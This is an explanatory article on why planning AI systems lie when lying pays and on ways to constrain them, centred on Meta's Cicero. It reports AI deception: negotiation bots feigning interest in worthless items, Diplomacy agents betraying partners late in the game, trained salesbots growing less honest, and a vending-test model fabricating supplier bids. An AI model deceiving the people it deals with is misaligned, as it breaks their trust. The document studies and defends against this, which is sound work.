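# Preventing an AI system from lying by constraining its planner: the Cicero case and its limits

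## Planners, negotiation and the temptation to lie

Some AI systems choose what to do by search. A component called a planning engine, or planner, generates several candidate options, predicts what would follow from each, scores the predictions and picks the candidate with the best score. Chess programs have long done this, with legal moves as the candidates and the estimated chance of winning from the resulting positions as the score. A planner can also choose among sentences to say to another person. This creates a problem that chess does not have, because a sentence may be false, and a false sentence may get the speaker a better result than a true one.

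A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. Whether a program can believe anything is disputed, but a program that announces one move while planning another comes close enough to lying for the word to be useful. Deception also includes true but misleading statements. Developers usually try to make AI systems honest through training. If a system has a planner, they can also change how the planner scores its options or make it discard deceptive ones. The main real example is Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often lie.

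### Why a planner lies when lying pays

A hypothetical program sells second-hand bicycles by text message. A buyer asks whether the brakes are sound, and the program's records show that they are worn. Its planner generates three candidate replies: the brakes need replacing, the brakes are fine, and the bicycle has had one careful owner. For each reply, it simulates the rest of the conversation several times and averages the sale price, counting a lost sale as zero. If the averages are $60, $100 and $75, the planner sends the reply that the brakes are fine.

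Nobody wrote an instruction to deceive. The planner compared the expected rewards of three candidate messages. If *U* is the set of candidates and *R*(*u*) is the expected reward after sending message *u*, the planner picks the *u* in *U* with the largest *R*(*u*). Whether *u* is true affects the choice only through its effect on *R*(*u*).

Predicted consequences can count for or against a lie. If the simulation extends to the following week, when the buyer discovers the worn brakes and demands a refund, the lie's expected reward may drop to $50. The planner will then send the remark about the careful owner, which is true but misleading. A planner that scores only success will tell the buyer about the brakes only if it predicts that evasion would also do worse than disclosure.

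The system may also be honest by accident. The component that writes the candidates may never produce the lie, or the simulation may be too crude to show the gain from lying. Neither is much reassurance, because further work on the system tends to remove these weaknesses.

### The negotiation bots of 2017

In an early demonstration from Facebook's AI laboratory, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built programs that bargained in English over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole collection, and the two had to agree on a division. If they chose to end without a deal, both scored nothing. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between human bargainers. The network wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise.

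Lewis and colleagues then added a planner. At each turn the network wrote 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, the program simulated the rest of the dialogue five times, with the same network playing both sides, and averaged the resulting points. It sent the candidate with the highest average. They noted that this might lead to deception. The people in the training data had mostly been honest, so a network that only imitated them would assign a low probability to a deceptive message, but a planner could choose the same message for its high reward.

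Against the purely imitative program, the planner raised the average score from 5.4 points to 7.3. When the researchers also trained the network with reinforcement learning (trial and error in practice negotiations), the score reached 8.3.

This last version feigned interest in items that were worthless to it, then gave them up as concessions. In one dialogue, the two hats were worth five points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first offered the human the ball in return for everything else, and the human refused. The program then gave up its claim to the books, saying that it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human accepted, so the program got all 10 of its possible points and the human got six.

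The paper mentions many cases of this kind but gives no count. The program in the dialogue had both the planner and the extra training, so the example cannot show which of them was responsible. The program made a demand that implied a preference it did not have. This was not strictly a lie, and a test for false statements would not have caught it.

The simulated partner was also a poor stand-in for a person. A planner picks whatever scores best in its simulation, but people may respond differently. Against humans, the strongest version came out only slightly ahead, at 4.6 points to 4.2, because people often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. Only 57.2% of its negotiations with humans ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitative program.

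These bots' networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the language models that bargain today usually have no separate planner. But training on results can gradually create the same pressure to deceive that the planner created at every turn. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarded a small language model only for the share of the gains that it secured when haggling over goods such as rice and soap. The model struck better deals and became less honest. Another language model rated honesty from 0 to 4, and the score fell by 0.35 when the researchers trained the buyer and by as much as 0.72 when they trained the seller. No part of the reward favoured deception, and one term in the training even kept the model close to its original behaviour.

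It is less clear how much the dishonesty itself earned. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested larger models without any such training, and those that knew both sides' price limits misled their partners but still ended up with the smaller share. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models by their results in realistic negotiations, provides weak evidence in the other direction, since telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with getting about 3.2 percentage points more of the deal. Profit and dishonesty also appeared together in Andon Labs' test of running vending machines for a simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's model set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents.

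### Diplomacy

Haggling over hats involves two parties and ends with a single deal. Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, has seven players and goes on for many turns, so a lie told early can have consequences later. Each player commands a European great power in the years before the First World War. On the map, 34 provinces are supply centres. A player may keep one army or fleet for each centre held, and the first to control 18 centres wins. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw. Only the initial allocation of countries is random.

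Players have to talk to each other because every unit has the same strength. One army cannot push another out of a province by itself. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move for that turn and adds its strength to the attack, so that two units beat one. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Most players begin with only three units, so a player who finds no partners makes little progress.

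Each turn opens with negotiation, mostly in private and often in pairs. Players may say whatever they wish, and nothing they say or write binds them. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so each player must commit to orders before seeing whether a partner has kept a promise.

The rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of The Game of International Intrigue* (2008), includes a lie among its worked examples. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, and then orders it to stay. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The German army cannot enter Prussia because the Russian army is still there, so the fleet cannot enter Berlin. A planner that scored only positions on the board would treat Russia's promise like any other candidate with a good predicted outcome.

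Yet a player who lies at every opportunity soon runs short of partners. Players need help from others to survive but must eventually stand alone to win, so the skill is largely in knowing when to stop cooperating. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured this tension in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). Their programs played Diplomacy using formal contracts about the next move instead of free conversation. One kind of agent assumed that its partner would keep the contract, simulated several actions of its own, and took the best one, even if it broke the contract. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

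The researchers then programmed the other agents to retaliate. After a breach, these agents chose their moves partly to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. When the researchers tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six such opponents, it kept 99.8% of its contracts. In the games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of about 101, when the gain was large and the others had little strength left to respond.

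These were broken commitments, and an agent can break a commitment without having lied when it made it. The result still bears on planners that use language. A tuned threshold, the equivalent of fear of punishment, produced an agent that kept its commitments for most of the game but betrayed other players near the end. The agent was better at estimating when betrayal would benefit it, but it gave no weight to avoiding betrayal for its own sake.

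### Cicero

Cicero played the full game in ordinary English. Its planner chose the moves and supplied the plans that its messages were about, and a language model wrote the messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 human opponents. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents; an equal split among the seven players would be about 14.3% each. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure helped to keep Cicero's mistakes from revealing that it was a program. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), adds that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other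 human players. Mike Lewis, who had led the work on the 2017 bots, was one of Cicero's developers. This time the team reported that it had controlled the agent's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful", in a game where dishonesty is common.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can try to keep such a system from lying by changing its training, the way it scores candidates, or its output.

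Training shapes which messages the system tends to produce. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a seller who persuades a buyer to view a house. The reward included a measure of deception, which tracked how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. The trained model scored 0.11 on this measure, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard instruction-following model. Its success at the task was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this drop significant, though a company selling houses might. The training made deception much rarer but did not eliminate it. It also leaves no explicit rule for developers to inspect, so they can only learn how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation by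 testing it there.

A developer can change the scoring without changing the candidates, by subtracting a penalty from each candidate that some test marks as deceptive. In the bicycle example, a $30 penalty on false statements would lower the lie's score from $100 to $70. The planner would then choose the evasive reply, which scores $75, and the buyer would be no better informed.

A check on the output discards any message that fails the test, whatever its score. If this filter flags the claim about the brakes as false, it blocks the message no matter how high a sale price the message would bring, but the system still sends the message if the filter misses the false claim.

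Penalties and filters both apply when the system chooses what to say, and both need a way to tell which candidate messages are deceptive. They matter most when, even after training, the system can still produce a lie and may score it above the honest alternatives.

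## Ways to remove or penalise deceptive options

Filters and penalties both rely on a detector. Let *d*(*u*) be the detector's estimate of how likely message *u* is to be deceptive, from 0 (certainly honest) to 1 (certainly deceptive). As before, *U* is the set of candidate messages and *R*(*u*) is the reward the planner expects after sending *u*.

With a filter, the developer sets a limit *τ* on the estimate, and the planner's rule becomes:

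choose the *u* in *U* with the largest *R*(*u*), among those with *d*(*u*) < *τ*.

A penalty lowers each score in proportion to the estimate:

choose the *u* in *U* with the largest *R*(*u*) − *λd*(*u*).

The number *λ* is the price of a certain lie. At zero, the planner ignores the detector.

A third method, conditioning, acts while messages are being generated and needs no detector. The developer gives the system's true plan to the component that writes the messages, so that it produces few deceptive candidates.

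### A false promise, a vague reply and a frank one

In a hypothetical game of Diplomacy, a program plays France. England asks whether the French army in Burgundy will support an English move into Belgium, but the program plans to send that army to Munich. It can promise the support, say only that it values the alliance, or admit that it needs the army elsewhere. The planner estimates that these replies would bring France 0.20, 0.17 and 0.16 of the game's points, respectively. A perfect detector for false statements would score the promise 1 and the other two replies 0.

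| Reply | No control | Filter | Penalty of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | 0.20 | discarded | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Vague reply | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Frank reply | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The planner sends | the false promise | the vague reply | the false promise | the vague reply |

The lie scores 0.03 higher than the next-best option, so a penalty of 0.02 is too small to stop the program from lying. The filter and the larger penalty both stop the lie, but as in the bicycle sale, the planner then chooses its next-best option. Here that option is an evasion, so England still doesn't get a straight answer.

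A developer who wants frankness must also penalise evasion. Suppose the detector gives the vague reply 0.3 instead of 0. With *λ* at 0.05, the three scores become 0.15, 0.155 and 0.16, and the planner sends the frank reply. A developer can produce such graded estimates by scoring the listener's beliefs, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in their house-selling experiment. In their model, a speaker can affirm, deny or leave out each fact, and an omission that leaves a false belief in place scores worse than a correction.

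A program that had to answer every question fully would reveal its plans to its enemies. Declining to discuss a planned attack in Diplomacy is not necessarily deceptive. Most developers would probably accept some vagueness, though they would have to decide how much.

### How large a penalty has to be

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a formula for the penalty weight *λ* above which a system always chooses a designated safe option. The formula divides each other option's reward advantage over the safe option by the size of its penalty when *λ* is 1, and takes the largest of these ratios as the threshold.

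In the French example, with the frank reply as the safe option and the vague reply rated 0.3, the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 1 = 0.04 for the lie and 0.01 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.033 for the vague reply. The planner sends the frank reply whenever *λ* is at least 0.04, provided that ties go to the safe option. But this threshold holds only for this decision. If a lie later in the game is worth 0.10 more than the truth, a *λ* of 0.05 will not prevent it. A developer who wants the penalty to work everywhere has to know the largest gain a lie could bring.

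A filter and a penalty can also select different honest options. With the vague reply rated 0.3, a filter with its limit at 0.5 selects that reply, but no penalty does. With a penalty below 0.04 the planner lies, and from 0.04 upwards it gives the frank reply. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, describes the general problem. A fixed penalty minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, and some acceptable compromises between them do not minimise that sum for any choice of weights. In the paper's example, the penalised solution jumps from breaking the limit to obeying it far more strictly than necessary, which makes it substantially worse on the main objective. The paper adds that penalties take a lot of effort to tune and turn hard requirements into trade-offs.

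If the detector is perfect and returns only 0 or 1, a filter never lets a deceptive message through, but it needs at least one honest candidate or a fallback such as silence. At each turn, the filter lowers the value of the chosen message by the gap between the best lie and the best honest message, and that gap has no upper limit.

With a penalty of *λ*, the planner lies only when a lie's expected reward exceeds that of the best honest message by more than *λ*. The developer gives up at most *λ* of expected reward per message, but the lies that remain are the ones that gain the most reward. A moderate penalty would therefore permit the same rare, late betrayals that DeepMind's contract-breaking agents committed.

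### Writing messages from the true plan

With conditioning, the planner chooses a move first and passes it to the language model, which writes a message to fit both the conversation and the move. Cicero generates its messages this way. If a model learned from games in which people's messages mostly matched their later moves, it will seldom write a promise to support England in Belgium when given a plan to march to Munich.

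Conditioning makes lies rarer but does not rule them out. If each candidate has a 2% chance of being a lie, a batch of 10 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a batch of 100 has about an 87% chance. A planner that picks the message with the highest reward will tend to pick a lie when the batch contains one. So a system that generates many candidates and ranks them by reward still needs a filter or a penalty after conditioning.

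The method reduces performance only slightly, because the system can still choose the most persuasive of its honest messages. It requires the system to form a plan before writing a message and keep to it afterwards. If the program changes its plan after making England a sincere promise, it can end up breaking that promise.

A more drastic approach removes the motive to deceive by training a system as though its signals had no effect on anyone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried this in two very small games. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 points to the player, and acting according to its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak) is worth 1. A weak player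 that bluffs by defending gets 2 points, while one that retreats is attacked and gets 1. Since the player is rarely weak, honesty lowers its average score only from 2.9 points to 2.8.

During training, the researchers cut the link between the player's action and the opponent's decision, so the player had no reason to bluff and learned to act honestly.

In the second game, one player knows a number and the other has to guess it. The first player usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. With the link cut, the first player learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the guess. The method had removed honest communication along with deception. Negotiation depends on influencing other people, so this would be a poor way to build a Diplomacy player.

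### Shielding

Reinforcement learning has an older version of this filter, called shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing a separate program, the shield, from a formal rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield can either give the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second arrangement, the agent can submit actions in order of preference and the shield takes the first safe one, which is equivalent to a filter that picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes.

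A shield also blocks actions that break no rule immediately but could lead to a violation later. In one example, a hot-water tank must always hold less than 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If it opened at 94 litres and nobody drew any water, the tank could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

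The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It works out the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, then permits only actions that keep the system in those states.

A shield for commitments would need the same foresight. If France promises Belgium to England and then to Germany for the same turn, France must break its word to one of them. The shield would have to refuse the second promise, because by the time France writes its orders it can no longer keep both.

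Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded system never breaks the rule as long as the real environment behaves in ways the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

Their experiments covered robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The car with a shield never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the agent performed the same with and without a shield, but only the shielded agent always followed the rules about when to surface. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In one grid world, the researchers also trained an agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield,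 and it never reached the maximum reward.

Enforcing safety barely lowered scores in these tests, partly because crashing and running out of oxygen lower the score anyway, whereas lying in Diplomacy can raise it. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. Such a model is easy to write for a tank that might overflow, but much harder to write for deceptive sentences.

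Sahbane and colleagues also built a shield against deception itself. It starts with a policy known to be honest and accepts a better-performing one only if a check finds no deception in any possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both of their games, including the guessing game, where cutting the link had left the agent with nothing to learn. The check was exact because the games were tiny; each lasted a single step, the other player's strategy was fixed, and the program could test every situation. The researchers expect exhaustive checking to become impractical in larger problems.

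*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that when outcomes are uncertain, even a strict shield that interferes as little as possible may block most actions. It develops shields that guarantee a chosen probability of safety instead. A deception filter requires the same choice between a strict guarantee and a probabilistic one, because almost any sentence might mislead somebody.

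Developers now also put shields around language models that use software tools. *MENTOR* (2026) describes two kinds. One acts as the model writes a tool call, setting the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raising the probability of tools that would advance the task. The other gives the model written advice, which small models may fail to follow.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reports tests of seven language models that chose one tool at a time, with and without a shield that blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model to choose again. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across models. With it, none of the 150 episodes run for each model was unsafe.

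The shield even raised one small model's success rate, from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a block the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped. A still smaller model always began with a forbidden command, and under the strictest setting it halted safely every time without completing the task. If a filter rejects a lie and asks for another message, a capable system may similarly find an honest one that serves its goals. These results apply only partly to lying, because a program can recognise a forbidden command far more reliably than a deceptive sentence.

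### The artificial conscience

Other researchers left all the actions available and lowered the scores of those that a classifier judged to be wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, called this an artificial conscience. They tested it on 25 text adventures from the 1980s company Infocom, in which a player types commands to explore a world and solve puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and rating the severity of every morally significant event from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and a simple lie 1. The games do little to discourage wrongdoing, and 17.2% of the actions that earned points in the expert solutions were immoral.

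The basic agent worked much like a planner, though it did not simulate the future. A language model proposed commands, and a network trained by trial and error estimated the long-run reward of each. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, served as the conscience. If its immorality score for a command passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, a penalty large enough to work as a ban.

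| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Large fixed penalty above a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty proportional to the classifier's score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Smaller penalty (0.5) in the training reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Large fixed penalty, with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Smaller penalty in the training reward, with perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

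The conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. A proportional penalty, like the one in the formula at the start of this section, reduced immorality less and lost more progress. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's errors. Its score for a harmless command is rarely zero, so a proportional penalty disturbs the ranking of every candidate, while the conscience's threshold leaves most candidates unaffected.

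The rows with perfect labels come closest to showing what the methods can achieve in principle. The large penalty almost eliminated immoral actions, and the researchers attribute the rest to situations the agent could not avoid. The penalty in the training reward left ten times as much immorality with the same labels. Hendrycks and colleagues see one advantage in changing the reward, which is that training can then take account of an action's consequences, and these sometimes decide whether the action was wrong.

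An agent skilled enough to finish the games would give up far more by refusing to do wrong than these agents did. They completed less than 4% of the games on average, so they seldom reached the puzzles that require theft or violence. The expert solutions finish the games with few unnecessary wrongs, yet their average immorality is 14.12. Lying also contributes little to the immorality measure, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about honesty.

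### MACHIAVELLI and its successors

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, manipulation, broken promises and other wrongs. They gave a game-playing agent a conscience similar to the earlier one, with separate penalties for immorality, seeking power and reducing other characters' well-being. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained similar agents on ten of the games.

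The agent that pursued only reward earned 29.7% of the available points. It scored 142 for deception, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100. With the conscience, it earned 27.7% of the points and its deception score fell to 98. The agent had learned to do well by deceiving, and the conscience made it about as deceptive as a random agent while reducing its points by about 7%. Results varied widely between games.

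Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to control an agent after its training was over. They mixed two sets of probabilities, one from the reward-seeking agent and one from a classifier that favoured actions without a particular fault. For an action *a*, the result is

π(*a*) = (1 − *α*)*P*(reward-seeking agent chooses *a*) + *αP*(classifier chooses *a*).

With *α* at 0.5 and the classifier set against deception, the deception score fell to 79. With *α* at 1, where the choice depends only on the classifier, it fell to 65. This method lost many more points than the trained conscience did. Agents that each avoided one kind of wrong earned an average of 15.6% of the points with *α* at 0.5 and 11.9% with *α* at 1, about what a random player earns.

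This method acts when the agent chooses an action and needs no retraining, so an operator can easily adjust or reverse it. It therefore protects people only while the operator wants it to. When the researchers set the classifier to favour deception in the agent with the trained conscience, the agent's deception score rose from 98 to as much as 162, higher than that of the agent with no conscience.

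The games also have a parallel to the vague reply to England. Across the steered agents, killing and physical harm tended to rise when deception and spying fell, and to fall when they rose. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games' scenes often offer a milder wrong, such as deceiving someone, as the alternative to killing. A developer who penalises only violence may therefore get an agent that lies more.

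Some researchers object to mixing morality into a reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that an earlier system's blend of moral penalties and ordinary rewards measures neither morality nor self-interest, and so gives no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) keeps morality separate from the reward and filters out actions that are likely to break a moral constraint. The practical objection is that an agent penalised for lying will still lie when the reward it gains outweighs the penalty.

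Overman and Bayati accept the trade-off but let the system adjust the price as it goes. The operator chooses a tolerable rate of violations, *α* (a different quantity from the mixing weight above). After each step, the program changes the penalty by the rule

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*),

where *ℓ* is the violation just observed and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *η* at 0.1 and a tolerable rate of 10%, one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. They prove that the long-run rate will not exceed the target, even if the situations arise in the worst possible order. The proof assumes that a safe option is always available and that the penalty can tell every other option apart from it.

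One experiment penalised harmful actions in a MACHIAVELLI game. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated them for one kind of fault, including dishonesty. The penalty for an action measured how far its fault ratings differed from those of the least harmful action available.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
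| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower the reward, but later ones did. Going from no penalty to a 5% target reduced the reward by about a quarter. The count includes only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the least harmful choice available, which is why the last row shows zero.

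The guarantee also limits only the rate of violations, so some can keep occurring, and Overman and Bayati warn that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. It also requires the program to learn soon after each step whether a violation occurred. In Diplomacy, a program could check a promise about the coming turn as soon as the players reveal their orders. If it gave a false account of its long-term intentions, it might not learn of the violation for many turns, if ever.

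## How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero plans its moves before it writes messages about them, so the honesty of its messages depends partly on how the planner scores moves. The planner considers one turn at a time. It predicts what the other six players are likely to do, adjusts those predictions for what would benefit each player, and picks the orders that should do best in response. The score for each move includes a penalty of the kind described in the previous section, which counts against moves that a person would be unlikely to make, whether or not they involve deception.

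### Predicting the other players

Planning starts from a model that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a language model on records of human games to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and the messages that one player has sent and received. The result is a policy, a probability distribution over the actions a player might take, where an action is a complete set of orders for all of that player's units. Cicero uses this policy as its anchor policy, which later steps can move away from, but with a penalty.

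An agent that relied only on imitating human players would be easy to manipulate through messages. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model then gave a convoy to Belgium an 85% chance. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the researchers think the model had learned this association without learning its cause.

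The planner also needs a shortlist, because it cannot examine every action. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million combinations. For each player, Cicero draws 30 actions from the anchor policy and adds 30 from a second model, which does not use the conversation but can suggest some strong moves that people overlook. Of these, it keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely. A betrayal that people would almost never commit may therefore drop out before the planner scores it.

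### Refining the predictions with piKL

Cicero refines its predictions with an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for games including Diplomacy without messages. It assumes that each player wants a good result but also behaves much as people usually do. For a player *i* with policy *π*ᵢ, facing the other players' policies *π*₋ᵢ, the quantity to maximise is

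*U*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ* *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected value, an estimate of the final score, and *τ*ᵢ is the anchor policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution strays from another:

*D*(*π* ‖ *τ*) = the sum over all actions *a* of *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as *π* puts more weight on actions that *τ* rates as unlikely. The number *λ*, called the anchor strength, sets how heavily *π* is penalized for differing from *τ*. In the previous section, *λ* was the penalty for a certain lie.

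Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL finds them by repetition. In round *t*, it works out *Q*(*a*), the expected value of action *a* against the current predictions for the other players. It then computes a new policy,

new *π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Finally, it averages the new policy into the running prediction:

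*π*ₜ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) *π*ₜ₋₁ + (1/*t*) new *π*.

The predictions settle towards an equilibrium, in which no player could raise *U* by switching to a different policy alone.

A small example shows what *λ* does. Suppose that England has agreed to withdraw a fleet. The anchor policy gives a 90% chance that England will do so and a 10% chance that it will attack instead, and attacking would gain England an extra 0.05 of the game's points. One application of the formula for the new policy gives these predictions:

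| Anchor strength *λ* | Predicted chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

As *λ* decreases, the prediction moves from what people usually do after such a conversation toward what serves the player's interests. A gain in value of *λ* multiplies the odds of the better action by *e*, or about 2.7.

Jacob and colleagues found that some pull towards human behaviour made the planner play better as well as more like a human. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL with *λ* at 0.1 predicted people's orders about as accurately as a pure imitation model did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that model against six copies of it. With *λ* at 0.001, piKL scored higher than planners with no such pull and predicted people's orders more accurately.

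It is uncertain how closely a given opponent will stick to human habits, so Cicero uses a variant of piKL called DiL-piKL ("DiL" is short for "distributional lambda"). In every round, the algorithm draws a value of *λ* for each player from a set of six, ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. The predictions therefore allow for both people who do roughly what the conversation implies and people who do whatever benefits them most. Bakhtin and colleagues also scaled these values up when the outcome of a position was very uncertain, because they had noticed that people seem less sensitive to small advantages in such positions.

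This planning is also Cicero's only defence against other players' lies. Cicero predicts what a sender will do from how people usually act after such a message and whether the sender would gain by acting differently. It doesn't explicitly judge whether the message is deceptive. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to a mutual withdrawal, the planner predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave, and Cicero withdraws its own. If the reply is hostile, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first, at Edinburgh. If England demands that France also give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, since moving them would leave it too exposed.

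Because conversations in Diplomacy are private, Cicero runs this process separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each. If Cicero is Italy and has told only Austria about a move to Venice, it should not predict France's moves as if France knew. But treating the players separately misses their coordination. If Germany has promised to support a French attack on either Ruhr or Munich, the two countries' orders will match, even though Cicero never saw their messages. To allow for this, the planner samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and gives more weight to those that fit together in ways typical of human play.

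### The value function

All these calculations need an estimate of what a position is worth. Cicero gets this estimate from a value function, a neural network trained to predict each player's final score. The planner works out the position that would result from the current turn's orders, then applies the value function to it.

The human games alone were not enough to train Cicero to estimate the value of a position well. The data contained only about 100,000 final results, and a result is a very noisy guide to the value of a position many turns earlier. The developers therefore used self-play, in which a program plays repeatedly against copies of itself and learns from the games. In tests against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the points with the self-play value function and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

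Self-play works best in games such as chess, where two players have directly opposed interests. Diplomacy also requires cooperation, and programs that learn only from each other can settle on customs that people do not share. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned without human data and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game without messages ("no-press"), one agent trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against six of those agents.

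Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then entered DORA and two versions of Diplodocus, a program that combined self-play with DiL-piKL and a human anchor policy, in a tournament with people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people. Among participants with at least five games, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The researchers also showed the games to three expert players without naming the agents, and all three picked a Diplodocus version as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

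An anchor does not prevent unusual play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced human players would avoid. He still does not play its full opening as Germany, because it commits Germany too heavily to one alliance for his comfort.

Simulating millions of conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so Cicero's developers left the messages out. They used CoShar piKL, a variant of piKL that keeps the combined actions of all seven players close to the combinations seen in human games. People had coordinated many of those moves in private messages, so the moves partly reflect the negotiation even without the text. With 35 candidate actions for each player, the seven players have more than 10 billion possible combinations, too many to list, so the team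 used an approximation.

The value function takes the board and the recent orders as input, but no messages. These inputs can show that one player has attacked another, but not that the attacker had promised peace. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships with other players over a whole game. Its estimates therefore leave out most of the harm that a reputation for lying would do to its position.

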